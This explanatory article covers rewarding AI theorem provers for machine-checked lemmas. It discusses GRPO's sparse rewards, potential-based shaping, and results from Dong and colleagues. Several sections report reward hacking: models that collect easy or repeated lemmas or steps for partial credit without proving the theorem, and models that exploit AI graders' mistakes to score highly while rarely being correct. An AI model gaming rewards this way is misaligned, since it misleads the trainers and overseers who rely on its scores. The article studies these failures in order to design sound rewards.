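# Machine-checked lemmas as partial credit for hard proofs, and how such rewards can be exploited

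## Proof assistants and the shortage of reward on hard theorems

Lemma credit is a training reward for AI systems that prove mathematical theorems. A person or a program splits a hard theorem into smaller statements, the system tries to prove them, and software checks each proof. The system is rewarded for every smaller statement it proves, even if it never proves the whole theorem. The idea is appealing because the usual reward is given only for a complete proof, which the system almost never finds during training when the theorem is hard for it.

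A proof assistant is a program in which people, and now AI systems, write statements and proofs as code so that a computer can check every step down to the rules of logic. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to Thomas Hales. Its users share a library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, and new proofs can cite anything already in it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

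### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, and the two are separate pieces of code. Take an exercise from *Proofs with structure*, a chapter of an introductory Lean course. Suppose r and s are rational numbers with s + 3 ≥ r and s + r ≤ 3, and show that r ≤ 3. The chapter suggests two intermediate facts, r ≤ 3 + s and r ≤ 3 − s. Adding them gives 2r ≤ 6, and the result follows. In Lean, with Mathlib loaded, that plan looks like this:

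```lean
theorem r_le_three (r s : ℚ) (ha : s + 3 ≥ r) (hb : s + r ≤ 3) : r ≤ 3 := by
  have step1 : r ≤ 3 + s := by sorry
  have step2 : r ≤ 3 - s := by sorry
  linarith
```

The statement is everything before the `:=`. It introduces two rational numbers, names the two hypotheses (`ha` and `hb`) and ends with the claim. The proof comes after the `:=`, so a trainer can fix the statement and leave only the proof to the model.

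The proof consists of tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be shown. *Tactic Proofs*, a chapter of Lean's official manual, explains how they work. Lean keeps a list of goals, each a claim together with the facts one may assume. A tactic either fails or replaces a goal with zero or more new ones, called subgoals, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. The word `have` states an intermediate fact, which is a subgoal until it is proved and a lemma afterwards. The tactic `linarith` tries to combine known linear inequalities into the one it needs.

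The word `sorry` marks a gap. Lean takes the subgoal on trust, prints a warning and carries on checking the rest. Code in this state is a proof sketch, and it already establishes something: Lean has checked the last line, so the theorem will follow if somebody closes the two gaps. Here each gap takes a single tactic:

```lean
theorem r_le_three (r s : ℚ) (ha : s + 3 ≥ r) (hb : s + r ≤ 3) : r ≤ 3 := by
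  have step1 : r ≤ 3 + s := by linarith
  have step2 : r ≤ 3 - s := by linarith
  linarith
```

(The theorem is so easy that `linarith` can prove it from `ha` and `hb` directly, without either intermediate step. The example is here for its shape.)

Tactics are programs, some of them complicated, and they can have bugs. But a tactic only constructs a candidate proof, called a proof term, which records the full argument in Lean's underlying logic. A small core program called the kernel then checks that term. The Lean manual describes a minimal kernel that "does nothing other than check proof terms". A faulty tactic therefore tends to cause an error message rather than a false theorem, although kernels have also had bugs, which a later section covers.

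A program can detect gaps in a Lean proof because `sorry`, which marks them, relies on an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's documentation warns that this axiom can prove anything. To confirm that no gap remains, Mathlib's manual page *Control flow* recommends a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Any program that rewards proofs needs a check like this. Without one, a model could write `sorry` as its whole proof and get only a warning.

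### Paying only for finished proofs

The AI provers discussed here are language models that receive a formal statement and write a proof. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts proofs, a program scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better attempts more likely. The simplest score is the outcome reward, which is 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Lean prover that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way. Each training round sampled 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 theorems.

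To turn ones and zeros into an update they used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same theorem. If attempt i earned reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, with a limit on the size of each step. A single success is enough to push the update strongly in a definite direction. If one attempt in a group of 32 succeeds, the average reward is 1/32 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the successful proof gets an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure gets about −0.18.

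Now suppose all 32 fail. Every reward is 0, the average is 0, and every advantage is exactly 0. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, who trained a Lean prover with GRPO and groups of 32, point out that only one term of the update survives in such a group, a penalty for drifting away from the original model. That term carries no information about the theorem. (A group in which every attempt succeeds is equally useless, but this is a problem of easy theorems.)

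How often this happens depends on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, a group of N fails entirely with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For groups of 32:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups that fail entirely | Average number of groups up to the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.4% | 1.04 |
| 1 in 100 | 72.5% | 3.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96.8% | 32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 313 |

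A model that proves a theorem once in 10,000 tries can in some sense prove it, but the model learns nothing from about 99.7% of the groups of attempts at that theorem.

This shortage of reward occurs with real provers. He and colleagues trained on 9,600 theorems, nearly all chosen because an earlier system had already proved them. With 32 attempts at each, their starting model still proved only 7,707, so every attempt failed on about one theorem in five. The largest model of Ren and colleagues proved 82.4% of a standard test set of 244 competition-style problems with 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% with 8,192. The model could therefore prove about 16 problems that a group of 32 attempts would usually have missed.

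*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared training methods checkpoint by checkpoint and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative test performance. This is at most suggestive evidence that the shortage of reward does much harm, because a weaker model will fail on more problems whatever the cause of its weakness.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using text puzzles instead of theorems. They trained small language models from scratch on games in which a key usually opens a chest, but a hammer is the better choice after the key has failed twice. They controlled how often the training games showed that switch, then applied a variant of GRPO. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned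 it. The expected number of groups with at least one winning attempt that used the hammer predicted success, and a run had even odds of learning the switch when that number was about 35.

The figure of 35 comes from tiny models in a toy world, and it changed when the researchers changed the training recipe. If it held for a theorem with odds of 1 in 10,000, it would mean about 11,000 groups, or 350,000 proof attempts. But the same experiment suggests that whether something is too rare to learn depends on the number of attempts. With four to eight times as many, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that all the earlier runs had failed to learn.

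Most trainers instead leave the hard theorems out. Ren and colleagues restricted their training problems to those the model could already solve some of the time, and He and colleagues discarded groups without a usable signal. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists other workarounds, including shifting attempts towards more promising problems and using known correct answers to repair failed ones. Filtering is a sensible way to save computing time, but it means the prover learns nothing from the theorems one would most like it to learn from.

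### What splitting a theorem could gain

Suppose the theorem with odds of 1 in 10,000 breaks into four lemmas, and the model proves each one time in ten. If the four successes are independent, the chance of proving all four in one attempt is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*. For a chain of H steps that each succeed with probability ε, the average number of groups of K attempts needed to get the first success is 1 / [1 − (1 − εᴴ)ᴷ], which is at least 1 / (K εᴴ). The number of groups needed therefore grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

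The model can instead attempt the lemmas separately. Ren and colleagues set this up by turning each `have` line in a proof sketch into its own theorem, with the earlier subgoals added to its hypotheses. In the example above, the second gap becomes the task of proving r ≤ 3 − s from `ha`, `hb` and `step1`. In a group of 32 attempts at one such lemma, about three succeed on average, and all 32 fail only 3.4% of the time. Proving the theorem in one piece takes 10,000 attempts on average, while proving the four lemmas one after another takes 40.

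This example overstates the benefit of splitting the theorem into lemmas because it assumes that success on each lemma is independent. In practice, an attempt that proves one lemma is probably more likely to prove the next, since the same trick may work for both. The whole theorem is then proved more often than the product suggests, so splitting it helps less. In the extreme case, where an attempt proves either all four lemmas or none, the theorem has the same one-in-ten odds as each lemma.

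The example also assumes that the four lemmas are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model proves each of three lemmas 90% of the time. For the theorem's probability to stay at 1 in 10,000, the fourth lemma must have a probability of about 1 in 7,300, and all 32 attempts in a group will fail to prove it 99.6% of the time. The model still earns plenty of reward, but nearly all of it is for lemmas it could already prove.

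The biggest assumption is that somebody already has the right lemmas. They have to be true, together imply the theorem, and be easier to prove than the theorem itself. Finding such lemmas can be most of the work of proving a hard theorem, and the arithmetic above leaves that work out.

### Why formal lemmas and not graded steps

Partial credit does not require a proof assistant. Yang and colleagues, who trained agents on simulated household chores and web shopping, gave failed attempts a bonus for reaching situations new to that attempt. The bonus helped in training. But when the researchers resumed failed attempts from where they had stopped, those that had explored more were not significantly closer to success, so the bonus did not measure progress.

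For mathematics in ordinary language, the obvious alternative is to have a second AI model grade the argument step by step. Such graders make mistakes, and models trained on their grades learn to exploit those mistakes. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on AI graders' step scores received grades above 0.9 while their true accuracy stayed below 4%.

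Graders also make mistakes when nobody is training against them. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models judge olympiad proofs, given a correct proof and a marking scheme. Even under the strictest rule, which required all three judges to pass a proof, human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. Stronger judges make mistakes too. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a strict answer check graded the same set of roughly 1,000 responses, and 12.7% of the responses passed with GPT-5.5 but failed the strict check. Some of these disagreements were the strict check's errors, such as failing to recognise the same value in a different algebraic form. But GPT-5.5 also gave credit for unfinished work, which is a problem for a grader that must distinguish real partial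 progress from apparent progress.

A formal lemma requires no such judgement, because the kernel either accepts the proof or rejects it, and fluent writing has no effect on the result. But acceptance establishes only that a particular formal statement has a proof. A grader's score, though unreliable, is supposed to reflect whether a step helps with the problem, and the kernel does not check that.

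## When credit for a lemma is sound

The kernel can tell whether a lemma has a proof, but a trainer who pays for lemmas relies on more than that. The argument for lemma credit has five premises:

1. If the proof assistant accepts a lemma, the lemma has a valid proof.
2. Proving the lemma is progress towards the theorem.
3. Paying for that progress does not change which behaviour earns the most reward.
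4. The formal statements mean what their authors intended.
5. On frontier problems, people or AI systems can state and prove such lemmas before anyone has proved the theorem.

Credit for a lemma is sound when the first four premises hold. A model then earns credit only for real progress on the intended theorem, and the model that earns the most is still the one that proves the theorem most often. If the last premise fails, the credit may still be sound, but models may never earn it on the problems where people most want it.

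Each premise causes a different problem when it fails. If the software can accept a false lemma, later steps can cite that lemma and derive anything from it. Even a rare bug matters in training, because one accidental success is enough for the update to make the trick more likely. If accepted lemmas are not progress, the model learns to prove true statements that do not advance the proof. If credit for lemmas changes which behaviour earns the most reward, a model can do best by starting many proofs and finishing none, even though each lemma is real progress.

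If the formal statements are wrong, the model proves a different theorem. The theorem's own statement matters most, because a misstated lemma cannot spoil a finished proof, where Lean has checked that the lemmas imply the theorem. But lemma credit is given before the proof is finished. If one lemma in a plan is misstated and false, credit for the other lemmas rewards work on a plan that cannot succeed. Finally, if nobody can find suitable lemmas without already having the proof, lemma credit may help to train a model on known mathematics, but a model working on an unsolved problem can be rewarded only for a finished proof.

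Later sections take up the evidence on checking software, formal statements and research problems. Progress and incentives need some theory first.

### True, relevant and useful lemmas

If we add a line proving that 2 + 2 = 4 to the earlier proof that r ≤ 3, Lean still accepts the proof, because a proof may contain facts it never uses. The new lemma is true but not relevant, since the argument for the theorem does not depend on it.

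A program can test relevance, at least roughly. In a reconstruction check, Lean verifies that the proposed lemmas together imply the theorem, as it did for the proof sketch. The program can then delete one lemma and run the check again. If the last step now fails, the argument needed that lemma. (The test gives an odd result for the proof that r ≤ 3. Since `linarith` can prove that theorem directly, neither intermediate step counts as needed.)

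A lemma can be relevant, in that the proof needs it, without being useful, in that it makes the rest of the work easier. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can be split into one lemma about even numbers up to 100 and another about even numbers above 100. The two lemmas together imply the conjecture, and the argument needs both. A computer can settle the first in a moment, but the second is as hard as the original problem. A lemma can also be useful without being relevant. Proving a special case may suggest a method for the general case, even if the final proof never cites the special case.

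Usefulness can be given a number. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, trained language models on mathematics problems with known answers. Earlier work had mostly scored each step of a solution for correctness or relevance. They argued that the score should measure progress instead:

progress of a step = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it.

If proving a lemma raises the chance of a finished proof from 1% to 3%, the lemma is worth 0.02. A correct restatement of the question is worth nothing because it leaves that chance unchanged. Credit should depend on the change in the chance of success, because a bad step from a promising position can leave a better chance than a good step from a poor one. In one example, judging steps only by the chance afterwards ranks a step that lowers it by 0.05 above one that raises it by 0.20.

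The definition doesn't specify which prover's chance of success to measure. Nearly every step scores zero if the prover is so strong that it succeeds without the step, or so weak that it fails even with it. Setlur and colleagues therefore recommend a prover that succeeds after good steps and fails after bad ones, and they found that it can be weaker than the model being trained. A lemma's usefulness thus depends partly on the prover, and the same lemma may help a small model but be worthless to a large one.

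Progress also takes many attempts to measure, because it requires two estimates of the chance of success, and estimating a chance near 1 in 10,000 takes well over 10,000 attempts. A lemma's usefulness is therefore hardest to measure on the hard theorems that lemma credit is meant for. Setlur and colleagues avoided these attempts by training another model to predict progress, but that brings back a fallible grader, which formal lemmas were supposed to replace.

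### A bonus for every lemma

Suppose a finished proof earns a reward of 1, and each proved lemma earns a bonus of 0.1, which the model keeps whether or not it finishes. One model proves five easy lemmas in every attempt but never proves the theorem, so it earns 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 per attempt. Another model attempts the theorem directly and succeeds 1% of the time, so it earns 0.01 on average. The first model earns fifty times as much, so training on this reward will push a model towards proving easy lemmas instead of the theorem.

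A smaller bonus can fix this only if the number of lemmas is limited. For the second model to earn more on average, five bonuses must add up to less than 0.01, so each must be below 0.002. The limit shrinks as theorems get harder, to 0.00002 for a theorem with odds of 1 in 10,000. If the model can write as many lemmas of its own as it likes, it can make up for any cut in the bonus by writing more of them. At 0.001 per lemma, eleven easy lemmas are worth more than a 1% chance at the theorem.

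Shrinking the bonus may not help under GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 32 attempts fail to prove the theorem, but 16 of them prove five lemmas and the other 16 prove none. The advantages are +1 and −1 whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.002. On a hard theorem, most groups fail entirely, and the model learns only to collect lemmas from those groups.

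People who train robots and game players met this problem long ago. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a soccer player that gets extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quote a real case from 1998, in which experimenters rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

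Language models do something similar when each step of a solution is scored. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models could earn very high total scores by repeating unnecessary steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that adding up step scores made a model write more "thinking" steps and fewer steps that risked a wrong solution. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often collect partial credit by restating early steps that reliably score. Its remedy is a penalty of 0.3 for repeating steps without reaching the answer.

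These systems used AI graders, but a better grader would not have been enough, because a correct step is still correct when repeated and five easy lemmas are still true. Machine checking supports the premise that accepted lemmas have proofs, but not the premise about incentives.

### Paying for changes in a score

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a general way to add reward without changing which behaviour is best. It uses the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a learner in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward. For a prover, the state is the theorem together with everything proved so far, and the action is the next tactic or lemma. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. Rewards k steps away are multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is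 a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

The designer picks a potential Φ, which is any function that gives each state a score. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that adding F to the ordinary reward, which is called potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With γ = 1, the extra reward is the change in potential. A bicycle that rides in a circle gains potential on one half of the lap and loses the same amount on the other half, so a full lap earns no extra reward.

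The reason is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Suppose an attempt runs through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, with γ = 1. The extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general version. If an attempt has n steps and earns the discounted total U without shaping, its total with shaping is

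U + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms have cancelled. The term Φ(s₀) is the same for every attempt at a given theorem because every attempt starts from the same state. As long as Φ(sₙ) is also the same for every attempt, the shaped total differs from the original by a constant. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that this preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just the best one. That matters here because no prover in training is close to optimal.

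Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) states precisely. For any extra reward that does not have this form, there is some task in which no policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it. The converse does not cover every task, but the example of the five easy lemmas shows that such rewards can do harm in theorem proving.

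The number of lemmas proved can serve as a potential. Klassen's slides describe an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which an agent had to collect four numbered flags on a grid in order and then reach a goal. The potential rose with each flag. A prover's potential could rise with each lemma in the same way, but the agent needed every flag to reach the goal, while a prover can prove lemmas that have nothing to do with the theorem.

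### The end of an attempt

After the cancellation, only the potential of the final state, Φ(sₙ), can cause problems. If different attempts end in states with different potentials, this term can reverse the ranking.

Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has an ordinary reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has an ordinary reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with potential 0, and with γ = 1, the shaped reward is 1,000 for the first ending and 110 for the second, so the learner will learn to choose the first when it should choose the second. The same reversal happens for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. An earlier proposal was to drop the extra reward on the last move only. Grześ shows that this does not work, because the states just before the end can also have different potentials.

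His solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt stops. The same state can keep its usual potential in attempts that pass through it and continue. Müller and Kudenko stress that the rule also covers attempts that the trainer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. Failed proof attempts often end this way, at a time or length limit. A model that has proved five lemmas when it runs out of time must lose all the potential it has built up. Otherwise, the shaping reward turns back into a bonus that the model keeps.

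### The example with shaping

For the five easy lemmas, we can set γ = 1 and make the potential 0.1 times the number of lemmas proved so far, falling to zero when the attempt stops. The model that collects easy lemmas then receives +0.1 five times and −0.5 at the end, for a total of 0. The model that attempts the theorem directly builds up no potential and still averages 0.01, so it now earns more.

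The table adds a third model, which proves five useful lemmas that raise its chance at the theorem to 3%.

| Behaviour | Outcome reward only | Bonus kept after failure | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five easy lemmas, theorem never proved | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| No lemmas, theorem proved 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Five useful lemmas, theorem proved 3% of the time | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

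If models keep the bonus, useful lemmas earn only 6% more reward than useless ones. With shaping, the model with the useful lemmas earns the most and the collector earns nothing, exactly as with the outcome reward alone.

Shaping withdraws the 0.1 bonuses after a successful proof as well as after a failed one. One could instead withdraw them only after failure, so that a finished proof with five lemmas earns 1.5. The model then gets no reward for easy lemmas unless it proves the theorem, but the scheme can still rank a worse model above a better one. A model that proves the theorem 80% of the time and always adds five unnecessary lemmas would earn 1.2 on average, more than a model that proves it every time without them.

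*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a milder reward of this sort for ordinary mathematics and science questions. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right one earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on how highly another model rates the reasoning. The paper has a theorem that this preserves the optimal policies, but a suboptimal model can still score higher than a more accurate one. A model that is right 85% of the time with top-rated reasoning earns about 0.85, while one that is always right with bottom-rated reasoning earns about 0.8. In the experiments, the extra reward raised average scores by roughly 2 to 4 points over the outcome reward alone. It only distinguishes among correct answers, so it doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails.

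### Where a learning signal can come from

Shaping solves the incentive problem, but the totals in the last column of the table are the same as those in the first, so a trainer that uses only totals gets no new information. In a group of 32 failed attempts, one that proved five lemmas and one that proved none both end with 0, so the group is as useless to GRPO as it was without lemma credit. A nonzero starting potential would not help, because it would add the same constant to every attempt and GRPO subtracts the group average.

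Lemma credit that a model keeps after a failed proof changes the training objective. Shaping that leaves the objective unchanged adds nothing to the total reward, so it can help only if the trainer assigns credit step by step. The tactic that completes a lemma then gets its +0.1 before a later deduction cancels it.

Potential-based shaping does not steer the model towards lemmas if the trainer credits each step with all the reward that follows it. After the second of the five easy lemmas, the model can still expect +0.3 from the other three and −0.5 at the end. The total is −0.2, exactly minus the potential it has already accumulated. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) derives the general rule that the shaped reward from any step onwards equals the original reward from there minus Φ of the current state. That potential was fixed before the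 model chose its next action, so subtracting it cannot favour one action over another, though it can make the estimates less noisy.

Shaped rewards encourage lemmas only if the trainer gives each step less credit for shaped rewards that come later. The same paper does this with a second factor λ, between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 each step is credited only with its own shaped reward, so the step that completes a lemma gets +0.1 and the step that ends the attempt takes the whole loss of 0.5. In the paper's experiments with balancing a pole on a cart, values of λ between 0.92 and 0.99 worked best, so slightly reducing the credit for later rewards can help.

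With short-sighted credit, the guarantee no longer fully holds. Such credit is unbiased only if the potential is accurate, meaning that it equals the reward the model can expect from that state. Counting 0.1 per lemma is accurate only if each lemma raises the chance of finishing the proof by 0.1. The five easy lemmas don't raise it at all, so short-sighted credit brings back part of the problem that shaping had removed. The premise about incentives now depends on the premise about progress, because rewarding a lemma before the proof is finished is safe only to the extent that one can measure the lemma's usefulness.

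This suggests that the ideal potential would be the chance of finishing the proof from the current state. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) interpret their rewards for single tactics as a rough approximation of this chance, though they claim no guarantee.

Setlur and colleagues came close to this ideal with their predicted chances of success. They credited each step with the expected final outcome plus a multiple of that step's own progress, and left out the progress of later steps. If they had included it, the progress terms would have added up to the final outcome minus a term that the step could not affect. Compared with outcome rewards alone, their method needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples and gave more than 6% higher accuracy. They also show that if the chances of success are the trained model's own, the update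 is identical to the one from outcome rewards, so the extra information has to come from another prover.

Shaping can also help learners that store an estimate of how good each state is, since adding a potential amounts to giving them a better first guess. But the theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko gave a learner on a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential and varied only its initial estimates. It learned quickly when the estimates started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. Provers are far more complicated, and GRPO keeps no such estimates, but there too a reward can have the right optimum and still be hard to learn from.

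An outcome reward can also give some credit to individual steps without any bonus. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that when several attempts share the same opening, GRPO in effect scores that opening by how those attempts turn out. But if every attempt fails, the opening gets no credit.

The conflict between lemmas and theorem largely goes away when someone other than the prover fixes the lemmas and the trainer sets each one as a separate task with its own outcome reward, as Ren and colleagues did. The prover then never has to choose between collecting lemmas and proving the theorem within one attempt, because the best behaviour on each task is to prove the statement it was given. Too many easy lemmas can still waste training time, and learning them may not help with the theorem at all. The conflict also returns if the prover writes its own lemmas and can choose easy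 ones, which a later section covers.

### Are lemmas worth having anyway?

One can object that this treats lemmas only as a means to an end. Mathematicians value lemmas in their own right, and a failed attempt that produces five new lemmas has not been wasted. On this view, a trainer may keep rewarding lemmas after a failed proof, because the trainer wants lemmas as well as proofs.

The reply is consistent. If a lemma really is worth a tenth of the theorem, then a model that proves five lemmas per attempt is doing better than one with a 1% chance of proving the theorem, and the kept bonus is correct. But the value assigned to the lemma needs to be justified. The most natural reason to value a lemma is that other proofs can use it, and we can check whether they can.

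In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) checked whether LEGO-Prover, a system that writes proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle, reuses the lemmas in its library. One part of the system proposes lemmas that might help with a problem and tries to write the proof. Another part proves the proposed lemmas, tries to make old ones more general, and stores them in a shared library. They ran the system on competition-style problems with several OpenAI models. With GPT-4o mini, it found 189 proofs over three runs and retrieved 583 different lemmas from the library. Thirteen of the proofs contained a retrieved lemma word for word, and no lemma appeared word for word in the proofs of two different problems.

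The researchers also looked for looser forms of reuse, such as copying a lemma with small changes. Models adapted retrieved lemmas for a single problem, but across problems, these lemmas were no more likely to reappear than lemmas the system had never retrieved.

Each LEGO-Prover attempt also used roughly 6 to 14 times as much computing as an attempt by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system without a library. With equal numbers of attempts, LEGO-Prover usually proved more problems. With equal computing, Draft-Sketch-Prove did about as well or better, and with GPT-4o mini it solved 35.9% of the problems, compared with LEGO-Prover's 17.5%. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), an earlier analysis of LEGO-Prover's published logs, had found only one lemma that two solutions shared. When the researchers stopped the system from sharing lemmas between problems, it performed about as well, though they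 tested this on only 12 problems.

This evidence comes from one system with models that are now old, and competition problems are an unfavourable test because they have little in common. Research in a single area would give lemmas more chances for reuse. Mathlib shows that formal lemmas can be useful beyond the proof they were made for, but its contributors choose lemmas with other users in mind, and reviewers decide which ones to accept. Without that selection, a flat bonus rewards a fact about even numbers up to 100 as much as a lemma that a hundred later proofs will cite. A trainer who wants lemmas for their own sake could reward a lemma when later proofs use it, but that reward would come late and again be rare, so it would do little to relieve the shortage of reward.

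## Rewards for lemmas that have been proved

Researchers use proved lemmas in three ways, and it is easy to confuse the evidence for one with the evidence for another. Suppose a system splits a theorem into four lemmas and proves three of them but not the fourth.

- If lemmas serve as extra reward, the failed attempt still earns something for the three lemmas it proved.
- If lemmas serve as training problems, the trainer adds all four to the statements the model practises on. A proof of any one of them earns its own reward, but the failed attempt at the theorem earns nothing.
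- If lemmas serve as a search aid, nobody updates the model. The system keeps the three proofs and spends its remaining time on the fourth lemma.

Only the extra reward is partial credit in the strict sense. The uses also fail in different ways. A badly designed reward can teach a model to collect lemmas instead of proving theorems, while badly chosen training problems mostly waste computing time. A useless lemma in a search slows that search but doesn't change the model.

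### Reward for lemmas from failed proofs

*Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically* (Dong, Mahankali and Ma, 2024) is the clearest example of lemma credit, and an early one. Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Isabelle proofs, using theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection. Human authors in the archive often prove helpful lemmas earlier in the same file as a theorem, and previous work had let provers cite them. Dong and colleagues hid these lemmas so that the model had to come up with its own, which made the task harder. With four attempts per theorem, one model proved 39.7% of the test theorems when it could cite the human lemmas and 35.7% when it could not.

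Their model writes a proof, in which it may introduce lemmas. It then tries to prove each lemma separately, and those proofs may introduce further lemmas, up to a fixed depth. The result is a tree with the theorem at the root. Isabelle checks each proof in the tree assuming the lemmas directly beneath it, much as Lean does with a proof sketch. A proof that passes this check is "locally correct". It is "globally correct" if all the lemmas beneath it also have correct proofs.

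A globally correct proof earns a reward of 1 and any other proof earns 0. The rule applies to every statement in the tree, so a lemma can earn 1 even when the theorem above it fails. In one case, the theorem was that the shortest path from a point in a graph to itself has length 0. The model proposed the lemma that no path between two points is shorter than the shortest path between them. Its proof of the theorem contained mistakes, but its proof of the lemma was correct, and the lemma went into the training data.

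The update uses a slightly different quantity. Each proof becomes a training example with the weight

w = γʰ × V(l₁) × … × V(lₖ).

Here h is the length of the proof, γ is a discount factor below 1 that favours short proofs, and l₁ to lₖ are the lemmas stated in the proof. V(l) is a second model's estimate of the chance that the prover can prove lemma l. A proof that is not locally correct gets w = 0.

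If a correct proof states no lemmas, only the length discount reduces its weight. If it relies on two lemmas with estimated chances of 0.9 and 0.5, its weight is 0.45 before the discount, even if the model has not proved either lemma. The method therefore gives some credit for a plausible plan, in addition to full credit for proved lemmas.

This rule removes most of the incentive to propose easy lemmas. An unnecessary lemma can lower a proof's weight but never raise it, because no V is greater than 1. Suppose the model proposes five easy lemmas in a proof that Isabelle rejects. The model learns to prove those lemmas, but the rejected proof has weight 0, so the update does not encourage the model to propose more like them. Dong and colleagues also removed lemmas that a proof did not need, and discarded proofs in which a proposed lemma directly implied the theorem.

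To make sure the model tried lemmas at all, Dong and colleagues forced it to propose some for the half of each batch where it was already most inclined to. Training ran for 20 rounds of 5,000 theorems each. New lemmas made up 37.7% of the stored examples the model trained on. Some of these probably restated known facts, since the paper's examples include a lemma that repeats an archive lemma in different syntax. The new lemmas were also mostly simple, which Dong and colleagues attribute partly to the size of the model and partly to the archive, where many human-written lemmas are basic facts too.

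They compared models that propose lemmas with models that do not, before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved, with 16 attempts per theorem on the archive and 64 on miniF2F. (MiniF2F is a set of 488 competition-style problems, split into a validation half and a test half. The test half is the standard test set on which Ren and colleagues report their scores.)

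| Test | No lemmas, supervised training | No lemmas, after reinforcement learning | Lemmas, supervised training | Lemmas, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, held-out files | 43.4 | 42.4 | 40.8 | 45.5 |
| Archive, files from after April 2023 | 39.4 | 37.7 | 36.5 | 39.5 |
| miniF2F, validation half | 46.3 | 40.6 | 44.7 | 41.4 |
| miniF2F, test half | 40.6 | 38.9 | 39.3 | 39.3 |

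The main reported gain is from 40.8% to 45.5% of the 4,300 held-out theorems, or about 200 more theorems. Both models propose lemmas during the test, so the gain comes from training, not from using lemmas as a search aid. Reinforcement learning without lemmas lowered the score by a point. This is decent evidence that rewarding lemmas can help a model on theorems similar to those it trained on.

The gain is smaller when measured against the best alternative, supervised training without lemmas, because learning to propose lemmas had at first made the model worse. That baseline scored 43.4%, and the final model beat it by 2.1 points on the held-out files and by 0.1 points on the newer ones, about two theorems out of 2,000. Even this comparison is somewhat unfair to the baseline, because the models without lemmas were trained with the human lemmas in view and then tested without them. One attempt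 by a lemma model can also take several calls to the model, since each lemma needs its own proof. On miniF2F, reinforcement learning with lemmas made no difference on the test half and lowered the score by 3.3 points on the validation half.

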